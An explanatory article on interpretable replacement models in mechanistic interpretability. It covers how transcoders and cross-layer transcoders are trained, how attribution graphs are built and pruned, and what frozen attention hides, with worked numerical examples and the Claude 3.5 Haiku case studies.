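# Interpretable replacement models: reverse-engineering, design, or both?

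## What is a replacement model, and why is it hard to classify?

A replacement model is a neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the original parts for more readable ones that imitate them. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal steps a trained network uses to turn its input into its output. Large language models are hard to inspect directly, so researchers build a readable imitation, find a mechanism in it, and report that mechanism as a finding about the original. It is not obvious that this inference is justified, because the researchers trained the replacement parts themselves.

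Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the best-known example. Their stated goal was to reverse engineer Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They did much of their analysis on a second network, the replacement model, which had 30 million "features" where Haiku has neurons. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and, ideally, stands for one recognisable thing. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". In the replacement model, features for Dallas first switched on features for Texas, which then combined with features for "capital" to push the output towards "Austin".

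So far, the two steps had been shown only in the replacement model. The team then suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself. Activity on the Texas features fell, and Haiku named other state capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The finding about Haiku therefore rests on both a reading of the replacement model and an experiment on Haiku.

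### Inside a transformer layer

Haiku, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First an attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from the vector at "Dallas". Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. If h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, then

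h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (The formulas leave out a normalisation step, which rescales the vector before each block reads it.) As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, the residual stream at any depth is therefore just the initial token vector plus everything that the blocks so far have added.

This additive layout makes replacement possible. An MLP takes in one vector and adds one vector back. Any other component that returned the same output for the same input could replace it, and the rest of the network would run exactly as before.

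The inside of a standard MLP is also simple to write down:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. One row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂ make up a neuron. The row measures how strongly a pattern is present in x, and the column is the vector that the neuron adds when it fires. If every neuron responded to one recognisable pattern, a person could read the MLP as a long list of rules of the form "when this is present, add that".

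### Why researchers looked past the neurons

Many neurons, however, respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Under a fairly strict test from Barez and colleagues, a neuron is polysemantic only if two distinct concepts each drive it strongly and tampering with it changes the network's behaviour on both.

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and a reading along one picks up traces of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this interference and work through the smallest case, two concepts stored in a single number. Let f₁ and f₂ be the strengths of the two concepts, both zero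 most of the time and positive otherwise, and store h = f₁ − f₂. When only one concept is present, the sign of h identifies it, and ReLU recovers its strength exactly. This fails only when both are present, which gets rarer as the concepts get sparser. By contrast, a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained, however rare the concepts are. Sparse concepts and a nonlinearity thus let a network represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but its neurons no longer each represent a single concept.

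Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons also appear without overcrowding, when perpendicular concept directions sit at an angle to the neurons. Recent measurements by Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also suggest that neurons are more readable than the field had assumed, so not everyone now rules them out as a starting point. But researchers began looking for a different unit because they believed neurons were the wrong one.

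### From listing contents to imitating a computation

The tool they turned to was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network trained on the activations at one place in a larger network, say the residual stream after layer 10. It expands the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz

Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises activity in z, so that only a handful of features are active on any given token. Each column of D is one feature's direction. People then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

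SAEs find many features that people can label, but they miss some. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features. The quality of the model's predictions fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

SAEs have a deeper limit that would remain even if their reconstruction were perfect. An SAE only reconstructs the vector it is given, so it can identify "Dallas" in the residual stream at one point and "Texas" at a later one, but it can't show how the network got from one to the other. To find out, a researcher would have to trace the "Dallas" feature through the MLPs in between. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that a typical feature there is a combination of extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity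 to account for.

That paper's answer is the transcoder, a wider, sparsely active layer that predicts the MLP's output from its input. Its training resembles that of an SAE, except that an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. Each transcoder feature reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output, so a researcher can follow a connection from one feature to the next without going through the neurons.

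The surveys differ on whether a transcoder describes the MLP's computation. Shi and colleagues write that transcoders extend reconstruction from activations to the computation of a block. Sharkey and colleagues group transcoders with SAEs and say that the whole family decomposes the activations going into and out of a mechanism, "but not the mechanisms themselves". Both descriptions are defensible, because a transcoder carries out a computation with the right kind of input and output, but nothing in its training ensures that this is the computation the MLP carries out.

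In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the methods paper behind the Haiku study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs at once with such layers and kept its attention blocks. They call the result a replacement model, describe it as a proxy for the original, and warn that it may use different mechanisms.

### Two programmes, two debts

Interpretability researchers have long had two ways to get a network that people understand: build a model that is readable by construction, or explain an existing model after the fact. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats these as the ends of a spectrum. They are easiest to tell apart by what each has to produce.

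Reverse-engineering starts with an existing network and must describe it accurately. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps, which they say apply to an engine as well as to a neural network: break the system into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. By their demanding standard, understanding a network's decisions means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. An account that matches the original network on familiar text but fails elsewhere would not meet this standard, however readable it was.

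Interpretable-by-design work has to produce a readable model that does the job itself. Older examples are decision trees, linear models and additive models, in which each input contributes separately and visibly to the result. A recent one is the weight-sparse transformer, which is trained with most of its connections forced to zero. According to leogao (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, its circuits hold across inputs and go down to single neurons. Another is a layer built from many tiny linear units. According to the project page for *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts*, people can interpret its circuits without training a replacement model on top. None of these models has to be faithful to an original, because the model a person reads is the one that produces the answers.

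The most common failure of the design programme is weak performance. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that models with built-in transparency typically do worse than ordinary ones on large and complex tasks. Opacity can also return in a model designed to avoid it. Barez and colleagues give the example of SoLU, an activation function that makes neurons compete so that a few interpretable ones dominate. The suppressed neurons still carried a mix of concepts at low activations, and a later normalisation step amplified these weak signals.

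### A foot in each

A replacement model imitates an existing network, and in that respect it belongs to reverse-engineering. The original network constrains it quite tightly. Ameisen and colleagues train their features to reproduce the output of every MLP in the original, rather than only its final output. They hope that this, along with broad training data, makes it harder for the replacement to work differently from the original.

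But the designers of a replacement model choose its readable parts. Ameisen and colleagues decided how many features to train (between 300,000 and 30 million for Haiku) and how heavily to penalise activity. They also let each feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones, because this made the resulting circuits much simpler. No MLP in the original model can do this, so some of the circuits' simplicity comes from the wiring the researchers chose.

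Dictionary size also affects which features researchers find. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. So when a researcher reports that a network has a unit for some concept, how specific that concept is depends partly on the dictionary size chosen before training. Training data matters as well. Sharkey and colleagues mention SAEs that lacked good features for refusing harmful requests when trained on general text, but had them when trained on chat transcripts.

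Existing definitions do not settle whether a replacement model is an intrinsic or an after-the-fact method. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the "critical computation path", so that changing them directly changes the output. After-the-fact methods rely on auxiliary approximations. This test does not specify which network's output matters, so a replacement model can fall into either category. It is intrinsic if the output is its own, because its features are on the path that produces that output. If the output is Haiku's, the method is after the fact, because the features are only an auxiliary approximation.

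Surveys have had the same difficulty. Barez and colleagues discuss transcoders among the methods for extracting features from trained models. They put MOLT among the methods for building interpretable models, although it also replaces an MLP with sparse trained components (linear transformations). Sharkey and colleagues include building interpretable networks in their chapter on reverse-engineering, reasoning that a network designed to be easy to decompose reduces the work in the first step of reverse-engineering.

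### As a description and as a system

A surrogate is any readable model trained to stand in for another. Whether it counts as reverse-engineering or design depends on how someone uses it. If they use it to describe the original model, it supports claims about that model and is wrong wherever the original works differently. When people instead use the surrogate as a system and rely on its answers, the original's mechanisms no longer matter.

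A replacement model can work well as a system and still describe the original incorrectly. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku's two-step route through Texas exists alongside a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. A surrogate that always went through Texas might match Haiku's answers every time and work just as well as a system, but it would be a false description of Haiku. A replacement model can also be useful for describing the original but unable to take its place. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a version of their replacement model that uses the original's attention patterns and adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce. Its output matches the original's exactly, but nobody could run it instead of the original, because the original has to be run on that prompt first.

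Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) describe both uses in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. They built a new kind of sparse layer, the Mixture of Decoders, and tested it as a substitute for MLPs in language models of up to 3 billion parameters. They give two reasons to want a substitute that preserves the original's performance. The first is faithfulness, since a poor imitation may miss part of what the original does, while a close one is "some evidence" that the new parts emulate it. The second is adoption, since a close enough imitation can permanently replace the MLPs, while a looser one has to run in addition to them, which adds computation to every use. How much worse the model predicts text after the swap is a useful measurement for both purposes.

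It is debatable whether one measurement can track progress in both reverse-engineering and design. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the original model's activations or outputs. A gain in fidelity might count as progress in reverse-engineering alone, if closer surrogates left less of the original unexplained but were still too weak or required too much compute to use in its place. It might count for design alone, if surrogates came to match the original's answers through different computations. Or it might count for both, as Oldfield and colleagues hope.

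It might also count for neither. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a sparse dictionary can always reduce its errors by adding features, until in the limit it has one for every example it has seen. Such a dictionary would match the original very closely on those examples but would be of little use to anyone who wanted to read it.

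## How is a transcoder trained to imitate part of a network?

To train a transcoder, researchers run the original network on a large body of text and record the vectors that enter and leave the MLP at every token. Each pair of input and output vectors is a training example. The original network's weights stay fixed, and training does not use the MLP's weights directly.

Two groups had suggested the idea before Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda gave it a proper test in 2024. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* they define a transcoder as

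z = ReLU(Wx + b)

TC(x) = Dz + d

where x is the MLP's input and z is the list of feature activations. This is the same form as an ordinary MLP with many more units. A feature's row of W is its encoder vector, and its column of D is its decoder vector. What makes the transcoder sparse is the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is λ times the sum of the activations. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active features, whose average per token is called L0, but this count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training. They therefore penalise the sum instead. Raising λ makes the transcoder sparser but its predictions less accurate.

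No single value of λ is correct, so Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders at several values on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, the transcoders preserved the original model's predictions at least as well as SAEs trained on the same MLPs, though the team tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. They also examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. That difference is small, and the stronger argument for transcoders concerns the connections between features.

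### Why the connections become tractable

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and finds that a feature for Polish surnames in the first affects some feature in the second. The effect passes through the MLP's neurons, so its size depends on which neurons each input activates. An experiment on one sentence measures the effect for that sentence only, so the researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires with no effect. An average over many sentences is more general but doesn't describe the effect in any particular one.

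With transcoders in place, the calculation is much simpler. When feature i in an early layer is active, it adds its decoder vector dᵢ, multiplied by its activation zᵢ, to the residual stream. The stream is a running sum, so this contribution is still there when a later feature j reads it with its encoder vector eⱼ. Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of i to j at the same token is

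zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the input. The second is a fixed number, which a researcher can compute from the weights before running any text. (Effects that travel between tokens also pass through attention, which the method treats as fixed.)

Taking the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding likewise shows which tokens directly activate the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

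Dunefsky and colleagues used these tools to work out what features respond to without reading the texts that activate them. They traced one feature back to a semicolon at the current token and an opening bracket, a surname and a year before it, and guessed that the feature fired on semicolons between academic citations. When they then read the texts that activated it most strongly, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

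The derivation has one approximate step, which replaces the MLP's output with the transcoder's. The resulting product therefore describes the transcoder, and it applies to the original MLP only to the extent that the transcoder approximates it well.

### Features that write to several layers

A model with one transcoder per layer tends to produce repetitive circuits. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLT-Forge* that similar features often appear in several layers, so a graph of the computation contains many duplicates of the same concept. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this duplication with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to later layers as well as their own.

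Let xₗ be the residual stream at layer l, and yₗ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Wₗxₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training normally learns a separate threshold for each feature. The prediction for layer l's MLP output adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

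ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

For example, D₂→ₗ holds the decoder vectors that features at layer 2 use to write to layer l. In a 16-layer model, a feature in the first layer has 16 decoder vectors, while a feature in the last layer has only one. All the layers have to train together because a change to a feature at layer 2 alters the predictions for every later layer.

The loss again has two parts:

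L_error = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ · aₗ,ᵢ)

In the second formula, Dₗ,ᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined into one vector, ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ is that vector's length, and c is a constant the researchers choose. The length is necessary because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoders, which leaves the output the same. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore adds about λ to the loss however strong it is, so the penalty is closer to a count of active features than the plain sum in the 2024 loss is.

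### A worked example

For example, a network might have two layers and a residual stream of two numbers. At some token, the two layer 1 features read the vector (1, 2). One reads the first coordinate and the other reads the second, and both have a threshold of 1.5. Their readings are 1 and 2, so only the second feature fires, with an activation of 2.

This feature's decoder vector is (0.5, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 1) for layer 2. Multiplying each vector by the activation gives a prediction of (1, 0) for the first MLP and (0, 2) for the second, assuming no layer 2 feature is active. If the true outputs were (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 2), the squared error would be 0.2² = 0.04 at layer 1 and 0.3² = 0.09 at layer 2, or 0.13 in total.

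The feature's decoders, laid end to end, are (0.5, 0, 0, 1), with a length of about 1.12. Multiplying this by the activation gives 2.24, and if c is 1, the tanh is 0.98, so the feature's penalty is 0.98λ. Two separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total penalty of 1.73λ for the same output. The lower penalty for a single feature can bias a CLT towards features that span layers.

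The first feature is inactive, but it could remove the remaining error. If its threshold fell below 1 and its decoders became (0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0), both predictions would be exactly right. The extra penalty would be about 0.35λ. On this one token, the change lowers the total loss only if that penalty is less than the 0.13 of error it removes, which requires λ to be below about 0.38. The original network produces the 0.2 and the 0.3 regardless of λ, but whether the surrogate has a feature for them depends on the λ that the researchers chose.

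### What the designer chooses and what the original supplies

In the example, the features' input vector and the two outputs they had to match came from the original network. The designer again chose the width, sparsity and wiring, and training found the best encoders, decoders and thresholds within those limits.

The designer also chooses the training text, which determines which of the original's behaviour the surrogate is trained on. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues mixed general pretraining text with data like that used to fine-tune the model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, using pretraining text, written-out reasoning and instruction data in a ratio of 5:2:1. They discarded every token whose activations at any layer were more than twenty times the average size. Nearly all of these were the first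 token of a sequence, so their CLTs learned almost nothing about what the network does at that position.

Whatever text is used, the training inputs come from the original network running normally. When a CLT replaces all the MLPs at once, errors from its earlier layers alter the vectors that its later layers receive, and it was not trained on vectors altered in this way.

Sparsity is hard to set because nobody can tell in advance what L0 a given λ will produce. Ameisen and colleagues found that L0 rose as they made Haiku's CLTs larger, so they raised the penalty to compensate. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials in that range gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. This criterion is sensible, but it is based on what readers need and doesn't measure how many concepts Haiku uses at once.

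Other teams aim for a particular L0 directly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, penalise the squared distance between the number of active features and a target. When Zhuo and colleagues tried this penalty on Qwen, it became too weak near the target to have much effect, and the CLT settled above the target, at 452 active features per token. About 41% of its features were dead, meaning they had not fired in the last 8 million or so tokens of training.

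Their alternative, TopK, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. This makes L0 exact without a penalty, and it left only about 3% of the features dead. In a CLT, researchers still have to decide how to divide the active features among the layers. Zhuo and colleagues compared two rules, both with 360 active features per token. The first allowed exactly 10 in each of the 36 layers. The second kept the 360 features with the largest total output across all layers, so the number of active features could vary by layer.

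Under the pooled rule, layer 16 had 14.4 active features on average and the last layer had 0.9. The predictions improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine, for a small gain overall. Someone interpreting the last layer would see about one active feature under the pooled rule and ten under the other rule, although Qwen is the same in both cases.

Chance also affects which features a transcoder learns, because training starts from random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that recurred when training started from a different random seed. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run. With a million features, the number rose to 22,000, only about 2% of the total. Most of the recurring features in the smaller transcoder also matched a single neuron in the original network, in both their inputs and their outputs. Features without a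 matching neuron varied more between runs and stayed closer to their random starting weights.

A feature that recurs across training runs probably reflects something in the original MLP. One that appears in only a single run may still be a reasonable way to divide up what the MLP does, but nothing about the MLP favors it over the alternatives.

### Skip transcoders

Sparsity limits how well a transcoder can imitate an MLP. With 32 active features, its output can respond to small changes in the input along at most 32 directions, whereas the MLP may respond along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, get round this limit by adding a direct linear path from input to output:

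f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The first term is an ordinary transcoder. The second, the skip connection, multiplies the input by a single matrix, W_skip, and involves no features. At the start of training, W₂ and W_skip are zero and b₂ is the MLP's average output, so the transcoder outputs that average for every input.

The team put SAEs, plain transcoders and skip transcoders into Pythia-160M, each with 32 active features. The SAE raised the model's prediction loss by 1.10%, the plain transcoder by 1.23% and the skip transcoder by 0.73%. To measure readability, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature and use that explanation to judge which texts would activate the feature. Its judgments were correct 70% of the time for the SAE, 79% for the plain transcoder and 81% for the skip transcoder. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model they tried, a skip transcoder raised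 the loss by 0.53% and an SAE by 1.60%.

These readability scores cover only the features. The skip matrix is dense, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to later work. McDougall and colleagues argue that the skip connection makes a transcoder more faithful, because parts of an MLP's behaviour may be linear and features should not have to imitate them. If they are right about a given MLP, the matrix describes that part of it simply and correctly; otherwise, some of the computation has moved into a matrix that nobody has interpreted. Either way, the skip connection is an improvement for someone who only wants a more accurate substitute.

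### What training costs

CLTs take a lot of compute and memory to train, mainly because of their decoders. Each feature needs a decoder vector for every layer it can write to, so Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for a model with L layers has roughly L/2 times as many decoder weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. That comes to about 20 billion weights to imitate the MLPs of a model with about one billion parameters. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would have needed about 4 billion.

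| Original model | CLT features | Training tokens | H100 chip-hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 300 million | 136 (17 hours on eight chips) | Draye and colleagues |

The two estimates assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, and are probably optimistic for a team without much engineering support. The Llama run took about two thirds as long as the smaller Gemma estimate, even though it used a smaller model, about half as many features and less than a third as many tokens.

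In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained several kinds of surrogate with the same codebase and chip, which allows a fairer comparison. Their CLTs took about three to four times as long to train as SAEs with the same number of features per layer. A CLT may still be the better choice. Ameisen and colleagues report that, with equal training compute, CLTs roughly matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders, depending on the measure, because they needed fewer features in total.

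Much of the recent engineering exploits sparsity. If only a few hundred features are active, the program can look up their decoders and skip the rest. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster this way. McDougall and colleagues report that a similar method makes the computation for a CLT grow roughly linearly with the number of layers, instead of quadratically as it would with a naive method. They also start each CLT from trained single-layer transcoders, leaving out features that closely resemble one already taken from an earlier layer.

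Storage is another obstacle. Draye and colleagues would have needed about 20 terabytes to keep Llama's activations for 300 million tokens. Rounding the numbers to 8 bits and compressing the files cut this to about 4 terabytes. But the rounding introduced a 12.5% error into the stored activations, so a surrogate trained on them imitates a slightly degraded copy of the original.

Researchers outside the large companies can now download a CLT or train their own. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, has skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues have since published the weights of their CLT for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. CLT-Forge is a free library for the whole process, from storing activations to drawing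 the finished graphs.

CLT-Forge also tried training CLTs directly on a score for how far features, rather than errors, carry the influence on the output in the resulting graphs. The results were unstable and noisy, so it returned to training on prediction error as a stand-in.

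## How does a replacement model explain a single output?

To explain why the original network gave a particular answer, researchers need another step after training the transcoders. They run the network on a single prompt and build a version of the replacement model that fits that prompt exactly. Ameisen and colleagues call this a local replacement model.

### Fitting the model to one prompt

The researchers first replace every MLP with transcoder features. Errors build up from layer to layer, so the model at this stage can be very different from the original.

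Next they freeze attention. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each token position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then copies information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights are the attention pattern. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but copying with a known pattern is linear, so the researchers record the patterns from the original network's run on the prompt and reuse them as constants. They do the same for normalisation, holding constant the number that divides each vector.

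Finally, they add an error term at every layer and token position:

error = y − ŷ

where y is the MLP's true output and ŷ is the prediction from the features. In the two-layer example above, the predictions were (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the true outputs were (1, 0.2) and (0.3, 2), so the error terms are (0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0). With these added, each layer outputs exactly what the original MLP did, and every later activation matches too, including the final output.

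This match is exact by construction, so it is no evidence of fidelity. Even if a useless transcoder had no active features and predicted zero everywhere, the error terms would supply every MLP's whole output, and the replacement model would still give the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. The local replacement model agrees with the original on the prompt, but the two may respond differently if someone changes an activation.

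### Nodes and edges

After the freezing, only the features' thresholds remain nonlinear. Researchers can therefore write the input to any feature as a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and draw those contributions as an attribution graph.

The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the candidate next tokens. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library that builds these graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, the library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. The value at an output node is the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

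An edge from a source s to a target t has the size

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. For two features at the same position, w includes the dot product of decoder and encoder vectors described earlier. If the source is at an earlier position, its effect has to travel through attention. Along a route through one head, the contribution is

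aₛ · α · (M dₛ · eₜ)

where α is the frozen attention weight between the two positions, M is the matrix the head uses for copying, and dₛ and eₜ are again the decoder and encoder vectors. The edge adds up all the linear routes, including those through several heads in a row. Routes that pass through another feature are not part of it, because they appear in the graph as separate edges.

A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before thresholding. Hanna and colleagues compute all the edges into a node with a single backward pass, the procedure used in training to compute gradients, treating the frozen parts as constants. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers can't trace an effect back past them.

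The smallest useful example has four nodes: a token, an error node, a feature and an output.

| Source | Target | Size of edge |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Feature | 3 |
| Error | Feature | 1 |
| Feature | Output | 4 |
| Error | Output | 1 |

The feature's input is 3 + 1 = 4. If its threshold is 2, the feature is active with a value of 4. Its weight to the output is 1, so it adds 4 to the logit. The error node adds another 1, which brings the logit to 5.

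These numbers show how the total came about on this prompt, but they do not directly predict the effect of removing a source. Removing the token's contribution of 3 would leave the feature's input at 1, which is below the threshold, so the feature would switch off and the logit would fall by 4, from 5 to 1. Even this calculation assumes that the error node would still add 1 to the output, but in the original network a different token would probably produce a different error.

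### Pruning and grouping

Real graphs are too large to read. With about a hundred active features per token, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep only the most influential ones.

To compute influence, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Each edge then gives a source's share of its target's input. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If A is the matrix of shares, the calculation is

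B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A covers paths of one edge, A² paths of two edges, and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

The team chose these thresholds by hand, and they greatly affect what a reader sees. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. A drawback of ignoring the signs is that two features that push the output in opposite directions and cancel each other can both rank highly.

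A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers combine nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". In the acronym example below, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters on this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

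Grouping features by hand leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the team's "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Labels can also be wrong. While studying addition, the team labelled one feature from ordinary text and so concluded that it was for sums that end in 5. It was actually for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They caught the mistake because they could check each feature against every two-digit addition problem. Most subjects, such as when to refuse a request, have no complete list of cases to check.

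### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with an example from an 18-layer research model. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the invented organisation's acronym with "DAG".

Their simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those for "Digital" and "Analytics" also feed a group they labelled "say DA_". The paths meet at a "say DAG" group, which raises the logit for "DAG". The features for each word also have direct edges to the output that run through attention alone. Other features indicate that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym already has its N, and these also raise the logit.

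When the team suppressed the features for each word in the original model, the features for the matching letter weakened, as expected from the graph. The graph shows almost no influence from "National". The team suspects that this word matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

### What frozen attention hides

For some prompts, the attention pattern is the part that needs explaining. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from the first "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally". These edges correctly show that attention copied the name, but they don't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

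Earlier research on small models had found a likely mechanism, the induction head, which attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. At the second "Aunt", it attends to the word after the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backwards on this example.

The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature active on tokens following "(B)", but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found that this gap made the graph essentially useless on many prompts.

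The graph also omits inactive features, although a model may give an answer because a feature was suppressed. For instance, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore doesn't show the "unable to answer" features. The team found them by comparing such questions with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin".

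Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. When the team gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the team could not trace the source of the refusal.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention patterns. Before a head produces its pattern, it computes a score for each pair of positions. One position supplies a "query" and the other a "key", and in a standard head the score is

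score = x_q · W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W is a fixed matrix. If features with activations aᵢ and bⱼ make up the two streams, the score becomes

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · W dⱼ) + terms for offsets and errors

Each term in the sum corresponds to a pair of features, one at each position. Researchers can list the largest terms to see which pairs made the head attend there. Kamath and colleagues call this query-key attribution.

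In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the team suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side of between 3% and 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens for 1945. When the team suppressed those features there and added them to another option, Haiku switched its answer to that option. But the team could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features became active, because error nodes obscured their inputs from other tokens.

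The scores do not fully explain the pattern either. A function called softmax converts them into weights that sum to 1, so a position may get a large weight because the others have low scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for all positions, but they still have to look for the important negative effects by hand.

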